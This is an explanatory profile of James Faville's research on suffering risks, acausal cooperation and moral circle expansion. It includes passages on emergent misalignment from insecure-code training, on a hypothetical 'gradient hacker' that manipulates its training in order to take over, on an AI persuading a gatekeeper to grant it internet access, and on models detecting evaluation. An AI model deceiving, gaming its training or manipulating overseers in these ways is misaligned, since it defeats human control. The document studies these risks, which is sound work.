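# James Faville on suffering risks, moral circle expansion and acausal cooperation

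## Who James Faville is and the ideas the work relies on

James Faville researches s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything that has occurred so far. He works with the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause such suffering. CLR's *Research Affiliates Program* (2026) lists his subject as "deconfusion research in acausal interactions and AI conflict". Deconfusion means sorting out muddled concepts until people can state a problem clearly enough to work on it. In an acausal interaction, agents take account of each other's decisions without any physical contact. Faville also writes about the moral standing of animals and artificial minds, and what their treatment in the far future might depend on.

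Little of this work is public. The only long essay, Faville's *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"*, is about what it means to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. The rest is an announcement of two CLR courses, a few minor posts (such as one on whether skilled hunting is unethical), and comments on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and LessWrong is a related site about reasoning and AI.

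Some of the comments are as long as short essays and include footnotes and probabilities. Others give only conclusions. In one of these, Faville lists the main points of two draft reports from his internships, one on animal advocacy that considers the far future and one on helping artificial minds, and apologizes for leaving out the arguments. Even the essay is tentative, because Faville writes that he is not very confident in any of the steps in its central chain of reasoning.

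Faville began his career in animal welfare. He studied linguistics at Haverford College in Pennsylvania, where he co-led the effective altruism group. He interned at Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors; Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of wild animals; and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which works on s-risks. In 2022 he was one of nine summer research fellows at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a separate organisation that also works on s-risks, according to its *Team* page.

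Faville next took part in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, according to an early version of his forum biography. He was in its "multipolar" stream, which concerns futures with several powerful AI systems instead of one. In a later version, he was a community associate at CLR and also did independent s-risk research. By then he had added "commitment races" to his interests, meaning contests in which each party hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other does.

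Until then, Faville had held a fellowship and a community role at CLR, both of which have ended. He later described himself as an independent researcher, and by November 2026 he was one of four people in the affiliate programme CLR had launched in June. CLR employs affiliates on renewable one-year contracts and reviews their progress every quarter, but lets them choose their own topics. Faville's views are therefore his own and may differ from CLR's.

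### The Center on Long-Term Risk and its courses

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) grew out of a Swiss student group that started in 2011. According to CLR's short history of itself, its researchers coined the term "s-risk" in 2016. CLR became an independent charity at the end of 2021. Its main ethical concern, according to its *About us*, is involuntary suffering, whether in humans, other animals or artificial minds that may exist one day. It also holds that large amounts of happiness do not easily outweigh extreme suffering, a contested moral premise that affects how much priority s-risks get relative to other dangers.

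As of its *Summer Update 2026*, CLR has two streams of research. The empirical stream studies "personas" in language models. These are bundles of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from, so training that strengthens one trait can bring out the others. In one example, Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues, whose *Nature* paper appears on CLR's *Research* page, trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans, and in some models as many as half the responses were misaligned. CLR is most concerned with traits that would motivate an AI to cause harm for its own sake. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* names sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness, and in 2026 the team decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

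The conceptual stream is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some contested resource. If it takes time for either to verify what the other has done, both may bind themselves, and the demands add up to 120%. One remedy is for each AI to add a renegotiation clause to its original demand. If both have similar clauses and still end up in conflict, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. The parties need not agree on a fair split beforehand, and the clause by itself does not require either of them to ask for less.

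The difficulty is that an AI expecting the clause to soften any conflict may raise its opening demand, and a counterpart that foresees this may refuse to take part. CLR thinks advanced AIs will probably use such schemes without prompting, but worries that AIs, or the people directing them, might close off the option by mistake before they have thought it through. One reader on LessWrong objected that powerful AIs would surely work this out on their own, and that tests on present models reveal little about later ones. CLR replied that the stakes justify making an already likely outcome more likely, and conceded that the evidence from current models may not transfer.

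Faville's own topic is closely related to this stream. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* groups safe Pareto improvements with "acausal safety", the effort to keep AIs from making high-stakes mistakes when dealing with agents they cannot contact.

The two courses that Faville announced were meant to teach people about this research. The *CLR Foundations Course* introduces newcomers to CLR's priority areas: safety among multiple AI systems, AI governance, malevolent or fanatical actors, how to reason under deep uncertainty, and strategy for reducing s-risks. The round announced in *Winter 2024 CLR Foundations Course* (2024), for which Faville was the contact, ran online for four weeks from 9 December, with a break over the holidays. CLR aimed it at people who had spent less than about ten hours talking with its staff about s-risks. The *CLR S-Risk Seminars* were planned as a more advanced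 program for people who had finished the course or already knew as much. CLR had not decided whether the seminars would last several weeks or a few intensive days. In early 2026 CLR ran its introductory course under a new name, the *CLR Fundamentals Program*.

The Center for Reducing Suffering already had an introductory fellowship on s-risks, so Faville explained on the forum how the Foundations Course differed from it. He called the two complementary. The fellowship gives a broad overview of s-risks and the reasons to prioritize them, while the Foundations Course spends most of its time on a few specific risks. For that reason, the fellowship did not count as preparation for the Seminars.

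### S-risks, moral patients and lock-in

CLR's technical definition of an s-risk covers events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means significant compared with the suffering one should expect in the future anyway. Someone who expects a lot of future suffering will therefore require an event to cause more suffering before counting it as an s-risk than an optimist will.

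An extinction risk is a risk that nobody will be left. If an AI killed all humans and then ran automated factories in which nothing could feel, that would be extinction without astronomical suffering. A civilisation that flourished for a million years while keeping trillions of digital minds in misery would have avoided extinction, but it would be an s-risk come true. Both could happen if an AI destroyed humanity and later created suffering minds for its own purposes. Nate Soares, as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summed up CLR's concern as "fates worse than the destruction of civilization".

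S-risks also differ in whether anyone wants the suffering. In an agential s-risk, someone with power intends it. Faville gave an example in a comment on whole brain emulation, the idea of running a human mind as software. He argued that once digital minds exist, a sadist could easily create many copies in extreme suffering. This worried him enough that he would support promising, non-confrontational efforts to slow the research. An incidental s-risk is a by-product of another goal, as when a society spreads factory farming across many planets because it wants cheap meat.

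Which suffering counts depends on which beings are moral patients, meaning that their interests matter morally for their own sake. On most views a dog is a moral patient and a car is not, even though smashing the car wrongs its owner. The moral circle is the set of beings to which a person or society in fact gives moral concern. The philosopher Peter Singer introduced the image in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). A being can be a moral patient and still fall outside the circle. Faville gives the example of fish, which most people regard more as living objects, whereas many communities accept that dogs' interests are important, even if they often fail to act on it. Moral circle expansion is work to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings.

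The urgency of that work depends partly on value lock-in, a state in which the values that govern the future become fixed or very hard to change. For example, an AI might rule permanently according to the values of the people who built it. If those people cared about dogs but not fish, no later campaign could change that. Faville uses "soft lock-in" for the milder case in which spreading concern for neglected species becomes much harder but stays possible. If neither kind of lock-in is coming, the work is less urgent, because advocates in the next century can make up for what today's advocates don't do.

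AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend it to have. For example, a system trained to raise a company's customer satisfaction scores might learn to send the survey only to happy customers, which would make it misaligned even if it did this competently. This definition doesn't specify whose goals count, so an AI that faithfully serves a cruel owner can be aligned and still dangerous. Some forms of misalignment are also worse than others. CLR would rather a misaligned AI be indifferent to humans than malicious, because an indifferent AI might kill people but a malicious one might keep them alive to suffer.

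### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

Faville's work on acausal interactions relies on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Its best-known puzzle comes from the physicist William Newcomb. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes when you choose. Should you take only the opaque box, or both?

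Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether or not that box is full, so the agent should take both.

Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box receive 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average payoff for any accuracy above 50.05%. Defenders of the causal theory answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and that a one-boxer has still given up an extra $1,000. Defenders of the evidential theory point out that one-boxers end up richer on average.

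Perfect predictions of human choices are unrealistic, but a computer program can interact with a copy of itself or with another program that has read its code. If two distant agents reason alike, one agent's choice is evidence about the other's, and under evidential decision theory that evidence can be a reason to act. Evidential cooperation in large worlds, a proposal for cooperating with agents one will never meet, builds on this idea.

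In counterfactual mugging, a reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over $100 on tails. On tails, it asks you for the $100. Suppose you know the coin has landed tails. Paying now gains you nothing, so you should keep your money according to both causal and evidential decision theory in their ordinary forms. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, against zero for a policy of refusing.

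An updateless agent pays the $100 because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned some piece of information, in this case how the coin landed. Supporters argue that such agents do better on average over all the ways the coin could have fallen. Critics reply that an agent in the tails world gives up $100 for the sake of a world it knows to be unreal. It is also unclear how much information an agent should disregard. In the mugging, it sets aside only the result of a single coin toss, but the same reasoning could require it to set aside far more, including evidence about whether the agents it trades with exist.

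## Why work on the worst AI outcomes

Many AI safety researchers try to raise the odds that humanity survives advanced AI and stays in control of it. Faville works on s-risks instead. He gave his main reason in a LessWrong comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a December 2021 post by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

Shlegeris lists several reasons why a researcher might assume that things will go badly. One is that the same effort makes more difference in some situations than in others. Suppose the chance of solving alignment is p = 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the progress researchers have made and d is the difficulty of the problem. As a increases, p rises at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Extra work therefore helps about 25 times as much when the odds are even. Shlegeris concludes that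 people should plan for scenarios worse than they expect if they put the chance of catastrophe below 50%, and for better ones if they put it above 50%.

Faville replied that this reasoning allows for only two outcomes, success and failure, when some failures are much worse than others. The value of a piece of work depends on how much it changes the probability of each failure and on how bad that failure would be. A small cut in the probability of a terrible outcome can be worth more than a large cut in the probability of a milder one. Prioritizing s-risks also requires believing that they are likely enough to take seriously and that people can do something about them now.

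Suppose, using invented numbers, that an extinction project cuts the probability of a failure that causes 1 unit of harm by one percentage point. It averts 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 units of expected harm. An s-risk project cuts the probability of a failure that causes 100 units of harm by only 0.05 percentage points, but it averts 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05 units, five times as much. If the worse failure caused 10 units of harm instead of 100, the s-risk project would avert 0.005 units and the extinction project would be the better choice.

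Faville also argues that most fields have several overlapping standards of success, and that the easier ones to meet can be more important. Avoiding astronomical suffering is easier than achieving a flourishing future, so humanity may well manage it without dedicated work. That work can still deserve priority if failure would be bad enough.

### Ethics, tiny probabilities and tractability

In a talk published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel called s-risks the worst existential risks because he defined them to have the largest possible scope and severity. That definition makes them very bad, but it does not establish how much worse they are than extinction. Tobias Baumann argues in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (2018) that the choice between alignment and worst-case work depends mainly on values. People who prioritise preventing severe suffering will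 favour worst-case work, and people who place great value on a utopian future will tend to favour alignment.

With the invented numbers, which project comes out ahead depends on how good a flourishing future is. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a flourishing future +1 and an s-risk −99. Compared with the flourishing future, extinction is then a loss of 1 and the s-risk a loss of 100, as in the example. Someone who thinks the best futures are as good as the worst are bad might instead put the flourishing future at +99, which makes the losses 99 and 198. The extinction project is then worth 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 and the s-risk project 0.0005 × 198 = 0.099, so the extinction project is worth ten times as much.

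Faville's argument therefore does not strictly require a suffering-focused ethics. Even on the symmetrical view, s-risk work does more good if it can reduce the probability of an s-risk by more than half as much as extinction work can reduce the probability of extinction. But few people would expect that if s-risks are much less likely than extinction, and the argument is far easier to make with a suffering-focused ethics.

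A well-known weakness of multiplying probability by harm is that a large enough harm can outweigh any improbability. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to cause some unimaginable amount of suffering unless you hand over your wallet. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number big enough to make handing it over look worthwhile. Faville excludes such cases by applying the argument only where the risk isn't "Pascalian", but gives no threshold. It also matters whether the test applies to the probability of the s-risk or to how much one person can change that probability. An s-risk might have a 1% chance of happening, while one researcher's career changes that chance by one part in a billion. People working on extinction face the same problem, so it doesn't by itself favour either cause.

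Tractability is a harder objection, because work meant to make AI safer could make some s-risks more likely. Michael St. Jules raised this on the EA Forum in October 2021 in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* Safety work lowers the risk of extinction, and a surviving civilisation can cause suffering on a huge scale. In the first version of the example, if one in a hundred of the futures saved by the extinction project turned into s-risks, that would cancel the project's benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, agreed with a related worry, that teaching an AI human values could also teach it what humans would find worst. These are reasons to choose safety projects carefully, but they also make it harder to know whether any project, including one aimed at s-risks, does more good than harm.

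### Losing less badly

Faville applied the same reasoning to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" idea. Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment, wrote in April 2022 that humanity would probably not survive AI, and proposed that people measure their efforts by how much they improve the odds of survival. Faville replied that this measure leaves out how bad the failure would be. He suggested that the more pessimistic people are about winning, the more they should probably work on "losing less absolutely". Shlegeris's curve gives this some support. If the chance of solving alignment is 1%, a little more progress on it achieves almost nothing, but people may still be able to influence what kind of failure follows.

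Faville's reply to Shlegeris also argues that rare failures can become likely. Shlegeris had argued that the training process, unlike a misaligned AI, isn't trying to defeat safeguards, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those that training might produce. Faville imagines a world in which AI progress has stalled but companies keep running training at the same level. Almost every model is too weak to take over, and there is a negligible chance of getting a safe model powerful enough to end the danger. However, each run has a tiny chance of producing a "gradient hacker", a model that manipulates its own training to preserve its goals and, in this case, can also take over, and training continues until it produces one.

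If each run had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing such a model, the chance of at least one would be 63% after 1,000 runs and 95% after 3,000. The argument depends on people learning nothing along the way, because the chance per run would fall if they improved their safeguards or stopped after a near miss. Faville's case still explains why "almost all models are harmless" is weak reassurance when the number of models has no limit.

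Success at intent alignment, which means getting an AI to do what its operator intends, could create its own dangers. Faville suggests that the risk of AI takeover may be low in some futures because intent alignment turns out to be easy. It would then be easy for malicious operators too. In those futures, general progress on intent alignment might even do harm, and it could be more useful to prevent misuse directly or to develop methods that favour widely shared values over the wishes of whoever runs the system.

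This possibility has become more pressing. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a forum post about people who give great weight to the far future, notes that AI systems can now work out what someone wants from a short, vague prompt. Ten years ago it seemed plausible that they would never understand human goals. An AI can understand a goal without adopting it, so this doesn't show that intent alignment is easy, but it removes one reason for thinking it impossible. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, is that it gives people power with which they could easily make dangerous technologies, so that even an AI that never goes rogue can lead to catastrophe.

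Faville doesn't conclude that researchers should give up on intent alignment, because it might help in most other futures, where malicious people would find AI harder to use. He also says it isn't apparent to him that failures in the low-risk futures are worse, and that he chose the case because it makes a good example.

### When an AI can prove it is telling the truth

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it works. Many researchers hope it will reveal when a model is lying. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has also written that looking inside models might let developers block all "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to break its rules) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

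Faville pointed out a possible downside of reliable lie detectors for AI in another LessWrong comment. Some of the ways an advanced AI could do harm depend on people believing it. Suppose an AI has to persuade a human gatekeeper to give it internet access. The gatekeeper may dismiss whatever the AI says as a fabrication if there is no way to check it, but a reliable lie detector would let the AI make a tempting offer that the gatekeeper knows is true. The gatekeeper would have more reason to distrust a tool the AI supplied than one people had built beforehand. Credibility also matters for threats between AIs, which Faville has written about separately.

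Faville was unsure whether interpretability would ever be good enough to detect deception in highly capable AIs. He saw good uses for it in weaker AIs, such as catching early attempts at gradient hacking. His warning is mainly for people who expect interpretability tools to work on powerful systems, because a tool that can detect an AI's lies can also confirm its true statements.

Current tools fall short of that. Some translate a model's internal activity into text. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes a possible failure in which the text states that a model was thinking about being evaluated when nothing in its internal activity represents that thought.

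Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, writes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he would not be comfortable relying on interpretability. He recommends combining it with methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, such as having a second model check the first model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Those methods also have weaknesses, since models can already detect when someone is testing them.

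For now, an AI cannot use these tools to prove its honesty. If a gatekeeper trusts them too much, a faulty reading could make a false statement look verified.

### Digital minds

Digital minds could suffer because someone wants them to, or because nobody cares enough to prevent it. Faville's example of a sadist copying suffering minds is of the first kind, called an agential s-risk. In that comment, part of a discussion about speeding up whole brain emulation research, he called the danger a "dominant consideration", even though emulation might let people escape death by becoming software. He also doubted that it would be safe to give emulated people power. Copying errors, an unfamiliar environment or deliberate changes to their minds could make them behave unpredictably, and at first they might be less trustworthy than biological people. He said he would support non-confrontational efforts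 to slow the research, but gave no examples.

Slowing emulation would solve only part of the problem, since a sadist could use any software that can suffer, including an AI that isn't copied from a brain. In a summary of his draft reports on the EA Forum, Faville proposed a broader measure: preventing the creation of artificial sentience until society can ensure that such minds are free from significant suffering. Creating them now would probably cause a lot of suffering in the near term, and could establish a pattern of exploitation that lasts into the far future. That exploitation would be an incidental s-risk if people simply wanted the minds' labour.

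Faville says a ban on creating sentient AI would be very beneficial "if attainable". One obstacle is that there is no agreed test for sentience, so a developer could create a sentient system without knowing it. Better theories of consciousness might provide a test, but they might also help people who want to build sentient systems. Faville expects advancing the understanding of consciousness to be slightly harmful at present, which would make it risky to pursue the knowledge needed to enforce a ban.

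Some people argue that only analog hardware can be conscious, so minds running on digital computers would feel nothing. Faville doesn't follow the argument, but thinks it would change little even if it were right, because people who wanted to create artificial sentience would use analog computers instead. The argument might matter if sentient machines would otherwise arrive before other kinds of transformative AI, because competitive analog computers would take time to develop.

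### If superintelligence comes soon

All of this may seem too slow if superintelligence is only a few years away. In *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*, posted on 25 May 2026, Michael Dickens argues that people who care about all sentient beings should ask which future their work assumes. If superintelligence is far off, they can do slow work such as moral philosophy, decision theory and traditional animal advocacy. If it is close and alignment is going well, they should try to make it care about animals and other sentient beings. If it is close and alignment is going badly, Dickens thinks that none of this work will help and that the priority is to stop superintelligence from destroying everything of value, for example by campaigning for a pause in AI development.

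Faville replied the same day that a great deal of research could still happen in a short time if automated AI researchers do much of the thinking. This makes foundational questions more answerable before ASI arrives, but it could also be a reason to leave them to AI. Dickens anticipates the suggestion to wait for superintelligent help, and answers that he cannot see how humanity would reach a stable future without solving some foundational problems first.

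Faville also denied that an aligned ASI would necessarily decide the future. Someone could use an obedient AI to launch a coup, and the result might serve neither humanity as a whole nor good values. Or an aligned AI from Earth could meet a more powerful alien one, in which case what people do now would matter in the long term only if it influenced the alien AI's decisions. A coup is much easier to plan for than an alien AI. Another commenter on the post also named concentration of power as a danger that aligned ASI would make more important.

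His last objection, which bears most directly on s-risks, is that even if humanity fails to align an ASI, research on decision theory could suggest changes that make the system do less harm to sentient beings. Dickens's third future counts failure as a single outcome, whereas Faville expects some failures to be better than others and thinks people may be able to influence which one they get. He offered this as a possibility and described no specific change. A sceptic of s-risk work could reasonably ask, above all, for evidence that such changes exist and that developers would make them.

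### How openly to discuss s-risks

An infohazard is information that could cause harm by spreading, even if it is true. Some people avoid discussing s-risks that involve threats, for fear of giving a future AI ideas. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, an EA Forum post, argues for discussing them openly. It argues that threats to torture simulated beings would not move most people, that anyone willing to make them could make easier and more effective threats, and that a superintelligence would think of the idea anyway. It adds that progress on s-risks has so far been neither massive nor clear, and that a small closed circle is unlikely to solve such a complex problem.

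Faville thought these arguments had merit but were not new, and that there were plausible replies to them. He recommended roughly the current level of caution, perhaps with a little more on some matters and a little less on others. He objected more strongly to making the case in public. When several people can each release a piece of information, the one who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Publication is also hard to undo. The public debate may lean towards openness, because cautious people often cannot explain their worries without revealing what they want to keep quiet.

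Faville advised anyone in this position to talk privately with people who are more worried, find out how widely opinions vary, and take the post down until they had done so. The poster answered that they had already spoken privately to many people and had heard nothing that changed their mind. Faville's procedure protects against one person's bad judgment, but outsiders must take the case for secrecy partly on trust.

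## Moral circle expansion and the long-term future

If whoever controls the far future doesn't care about some kinds of beings, enormous numbers of them may suffer. Some effective altruists therefore want to expand humanity's moral circle now. Faville examines this idea in *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"*, which he wrote mostly in 2022 and posted on 25 October 2023, according to the EA Forum's *Moral circle expansion* page. His analysis is tentative, and he would prefer that people use the term "moral circle" less and discuss the specific effects of helping particular groups.

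Moral concern for some groups has shrunk over time, although the metaphor of an expanding circle suggests that concern spreads steadily outwards. Singer took the metaphor from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who described a circle growing from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. Yet many societies care less about their ancestors than they once did. There is also no obvious scale of distance on which to place a dog, a foreigner and a person born in 500 years. Concern for one group may do little to increase concern for another, and nothing guarantees that the circle will keep growing.

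Faville hoped these criticisms would make room for other models, and planned to publish one in a sequel, *The AMS model of advocacy*. In an earlier draft, *The hidden complexities of "moral circles"*, he expected to have the sequel ready within weeks or months. It doesn't seem to have appeared, and his forum profile didn't mention it as of November 2026.

### Five ways to define the circle

Faville wants a definition that helps advocates see where to intervene and measure their progress. He discusses five choices, starting with whether the moral circle consists of attitudes or behaviour. In one example, John doesn't think animals' interests matter, but he is vegan because he believes cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to people. Mary thinks their interests do matter, but she doesn't change her behaviour because it would take too much effort or other causes seem more urgent. Only Mary's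 circle includes animals if circles consist of attitudes, and only John's does if they consist of behaviour.

Susan also cares about animals, but she supports factory farming because she believes that existing is always better than not existing. Faville thinks she is very mistaken about what is good for animals, but that they are still in her moral circle, because the term describes how much people care, not whether their concern helps. A society could therefore expand its moral circle and yet treat animals worse. Faville very tentatively considers attitudes the more important target, although trying to change them may be slightly more likely to backfire.

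Another choice is whether to take account of special duties. Someone might agree that animals matter but put their own family first. This would count against them under a "partial" definition, but not under an "impartial" one, which covers only how people weigh an animal's interests against other interests in general. Faville suspects the impartial definition is more useful for thinking about the far future. His reason is fairly weak, because he also expects abundance to make all such conflicts less important. If cultured meat becomes cheap and tastes the same, people won't have to choose between sparing animals and eating meat, whatever duties they think they have.

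Faville prefers to measure concern by degrees instead of asking only whether a being is inside the moral circle. In a rich future, minimal concern might be enough to protect a group, which would make a simple threshold useful, but nobody knows where to set it. Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles* (2020), by Michael Aird, also stresses that people can think two beings matter without thinking they matter equally. Rafael Ruiz's *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026) separates the circle's width, meaning who counts, from its depth, meaning how much weight their interests get. Singer holds that comparable interests count equally no matter whose they are. Ruiz attributes a hierarchical view to the philosopher Shelly Kagan and most ordinary people, in which everyone may count, but strangers and animals count for less.

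The last two choices concern groups. A country's moral circle could be an aggregate of its citizens' attitudes, or could also depend on factors such as its laws and how many animals it farms. Faville is very unsure which is better and recommends looking at both. Anyone who aggregates attitudes must also decide whether to give influential people more weight. He thinks differences in influence are large and partly predictable, but that reporting the views of legislators or software engineers separately is usually clearer than building them into an average.

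### Why present attitudes might matter

Faville's argument for focusing on attitudes has three steps: present attitudes shape future attitudes, which shape future behaviour, which determines how well future beings live. He defends them in reverse order.

What happens to moral patients in the far future will mostly depend on what the decision-makers of that time do. These might be ordinary people in a democracy, or otherwise an elite or AIs. The main objection is that some present actions could affect the far future without relying on them. Extinction would leave no human decision-makers, and preventing microbes from spreading to other planets might avert a great deal of wild animal suffering even if nobody could help later. Faville finds this kind of intervention promising, but thinks an unaligned AI would probably undo it or make it irrelevant.

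Behaviour depends on attitudes, knowledge and circumstances. Faville expects future decision-makers to know more than people do now and to have more control over their surroundings, so what they want should increasingly determine what they do. This would be less true in a stable totalitarian state that controlled information, or in a civilisation whose parts had stopped communicating. More knowledge also might not correct mistakes like Susan's, since hers is a mistake about value.

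The link from present to future attitudes is the most debatable. Faville thinks an AI built to follow people's "extrapolated volition", meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, would probably give more weight to how they wish they behaved than to how they do behave. In that case, Mary's belief that animals matter would count for more than her diet. A permanent world government or advanced brainwashing would also be more likely to lock in attitudes than habits.

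On the other side, people often adjust their beliefs to fit their habits. A meat-eater who is persuaded that pigs matter may later decide that they don't, because that is more comfortable than giving up pork. Changing the habit first, for instance with better meat substitutes, might therefore have a more lasting effect on attitudes. But changes in diet can be short-lived too. Faville worried in a comment that some people who give up vegetarianism become disillusioned opponents of animal advocacy, though a survey in which 37% of former vegetarians were interested in trying again somewhat reassured him.

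If each of these three steps had an independent 70% chance of being right, there would be only a 34% chance that all three were right. Changing attitudes could still be useful if one step were wrong, but it would be harder to argue that it is better than changing behaviour.

### If values keep changing

Faville argues that advocacy today can make a lasting difference even if values change unpredictably over the centuries. He illustrates this with a random walk, in which a society's concern for animals starts at 0 and moves up or down one point at random each century. If advocates had raised the starting point to 2, the same random moves would leave concern 2 points higher in every century, a cumulative gain of 200 points over 100 centuries.

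This assumes that values don't tend to drift back to where they were. If half of any head start disappeared each century, the total gain could not exceed 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 points, however long the future lasted. People's tendency to fit their beliefs to their habits might erode a head start in this way. Value lock-in would have the opposite effect, because a head start that survived until then could become permanent.

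Faville points out that the argument also fails if values can invert, so that strong concern turns into strong hostility. Suppose one reversal may occur, with probability q. The expected head start afterwards is (1 − q)k − qk = (1 − 2q)k, which is positive if q is below 50%. But if hostility does three times as much harm as the same amount of concern does good, the expected benefit is (1 − q)k − 3qk = (1 − 4q)k, and advocacy does more harm than good on average if q is above 25%.

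Faville thinks the antislavery movement shows that advocates can bring about widespread, lasting changes in values. That precedent is less encouraging if slavery declined mainly because economies changed. In that case, advocates might do more good by developing cheap alternatives to meat than by persuading people that animals matter.

### How advocacy could backfire

Backfire risk is the chance that efforts to help a group leave it worse off or damage the future in another way. One danger is polarisation. In the United States, animal advocacy is more popular on the left, so parts of the right might come to treat indifference to animals as a sign of loyalty. Faville weakly believes that Republicans would be more likely to eat extra meat if most Democrats were visibly vegan than if most Democrats merely said they cared about animals. Spending huge sums on insect welfare might also damage a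 movement's reputation more than endorsing the cause would. Both reactions depend on people noticing the behaviour, so quieter changes are safer.

Changing attitudes also has risks. Susan's reasoning is known as the "logic of the larder", the view that farming is good for animals because they would never have lived without it. If people who believe this came to care more about animals, they might farm more of them. People who think wild animals are always better off without human interference might likewise become more determined to prevent anyone from helping them.

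Faville's most unusual worry is that an AI could end up with the opposite of the values its developers tried to give it. A programming mistake might flip the sign of its goal, so that an AI meant to increase animals' welfare minimizes it instead. An AI that had never learned to care about animals would at least have no reason to make them suffer.

Values that are only slightly wrong could also lead to terrible outcomes, which is known as a near miss. Faville imagines an AI that is supposed to help humans but learns that helping means improving the life of someone who is badly off. If it tries to help as often as possible and its values don't count causing harm as bad, it may put people in misery so that it can rescue them, and the result might be worse than an empty world.

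He also mentions the "Waluigi effect", the idea that teaching a chatbot to play a character makes it easier to bring out the character's opposite. It is named after the villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. If the effect is real, which Faville doesn't assume, a chatbot trained to care about animals might have a hidden persona that hates them.

The insecure-code experiment by Betley, Warncke and colleagues provides some support for the broader worry, because narrow training changed the models' character far beyond the task. The models also became hostile to people they had been trained to help, which is what inversion would look like. But a simpler explanation may be that training the models on harmful behaviour produced more of it. A better test of Faville's idea would be to train some models to care about animals, make them and similar models without that training misaligned,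 and see which group treats animals worse.

Overall, Faville is more concerned that efforts to change attitudes will backfire than that efforts to change behaviour will. This counts against attitude change, the target he prefers, because attitudes' influence on the future makes mistakes about them more harmful as well as making them valuable to change. He doesn't think advocates should give up, but says they should strongly prefer strategies that seem safe against the risks people have already identified.

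### The values of AI developers

Faville considers whether advocates should try to influence the few people who might build the AI that shapes the future, both if alignment fails and if it succeeds.

If alignment failed, the AI wouldn't inherit its developers' values, but their technical choices could still affect how much suffering it caused. For example, one proposal for getting an AI to accept being switched off is to give it the reward it would have earned by continuing to run. To calculate that reward, the AI might run a simulation so detailed that the beings in it could suffer. Faville doesn't think this example is a large concern, but it shows how alignment methods could differ in ways that matter to digital minds. Developers who cared about non-humans might also pay more attention to preventing conflict between AIs. Because of competition and technical constraints, individual developers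 probably have little say over an AI's most basic design, though they may have more control over the details.

If alignment succeeded, developers could give an AI their own values, which might then last indefinitely. Even developers who tried to stay neutral would have to make some moral decisions. Should an AI that follows humanity's extrapolated volition also consider what animals would want, or only if humans would want it to? When developers ask an AI what the world will be like after they release it, should they ask about animals and digital minds? If everyone gets a powerful AI assistant that cannot be used against other people, can people still use theirs to torture animals?

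Despite these examples, Faville doubts that developers' moral attitudes will have an outsize influence on the long-term future, and he is unsure whether more animal advocacy would change those attitudes. He also fears that targeting developers directly could backfire. He sees a modest case for continuing friendly outreach where many developers live, but gives it little weight because it would mean spending less in countries where farmed animals have few advocates. His doubt about developers' influence is easier to accept if alignment fails than if it succeeds. A company that decides what its AI may do to animals is making a moral choice, even if its staff don't see it that way, and lock-in could make that choice permanent.

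### Preventing hatred

Faville argues that stopping people from hating a group could be more important than getting them to care more, which is what most advocates try to do. A being needs many things to have a good life, but one thing can be enough to ruin it. Extreme suffering may also be easier to produce than extreme happiness, and may matter more. Finally, if a group will do well by default, the main remaining danger may be that someone deliberately harms it. Suppose substitutes replace meat entirely and the only farmed animals live in sanctuaries. Large numbers of them would then suffer only if someone chose to bring them back, out of cruelty or a mistaken idea of what is good for them.

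This part of the essay is the most closely connected to s-risks, because hatred could lead to agential s-risks, the kind that someone intends. Faville thinks this would most likely happen if people who hate a group influenced the values of an AI that rules the world. In a future with few restrictions on individuals, they could also harm the group directly.

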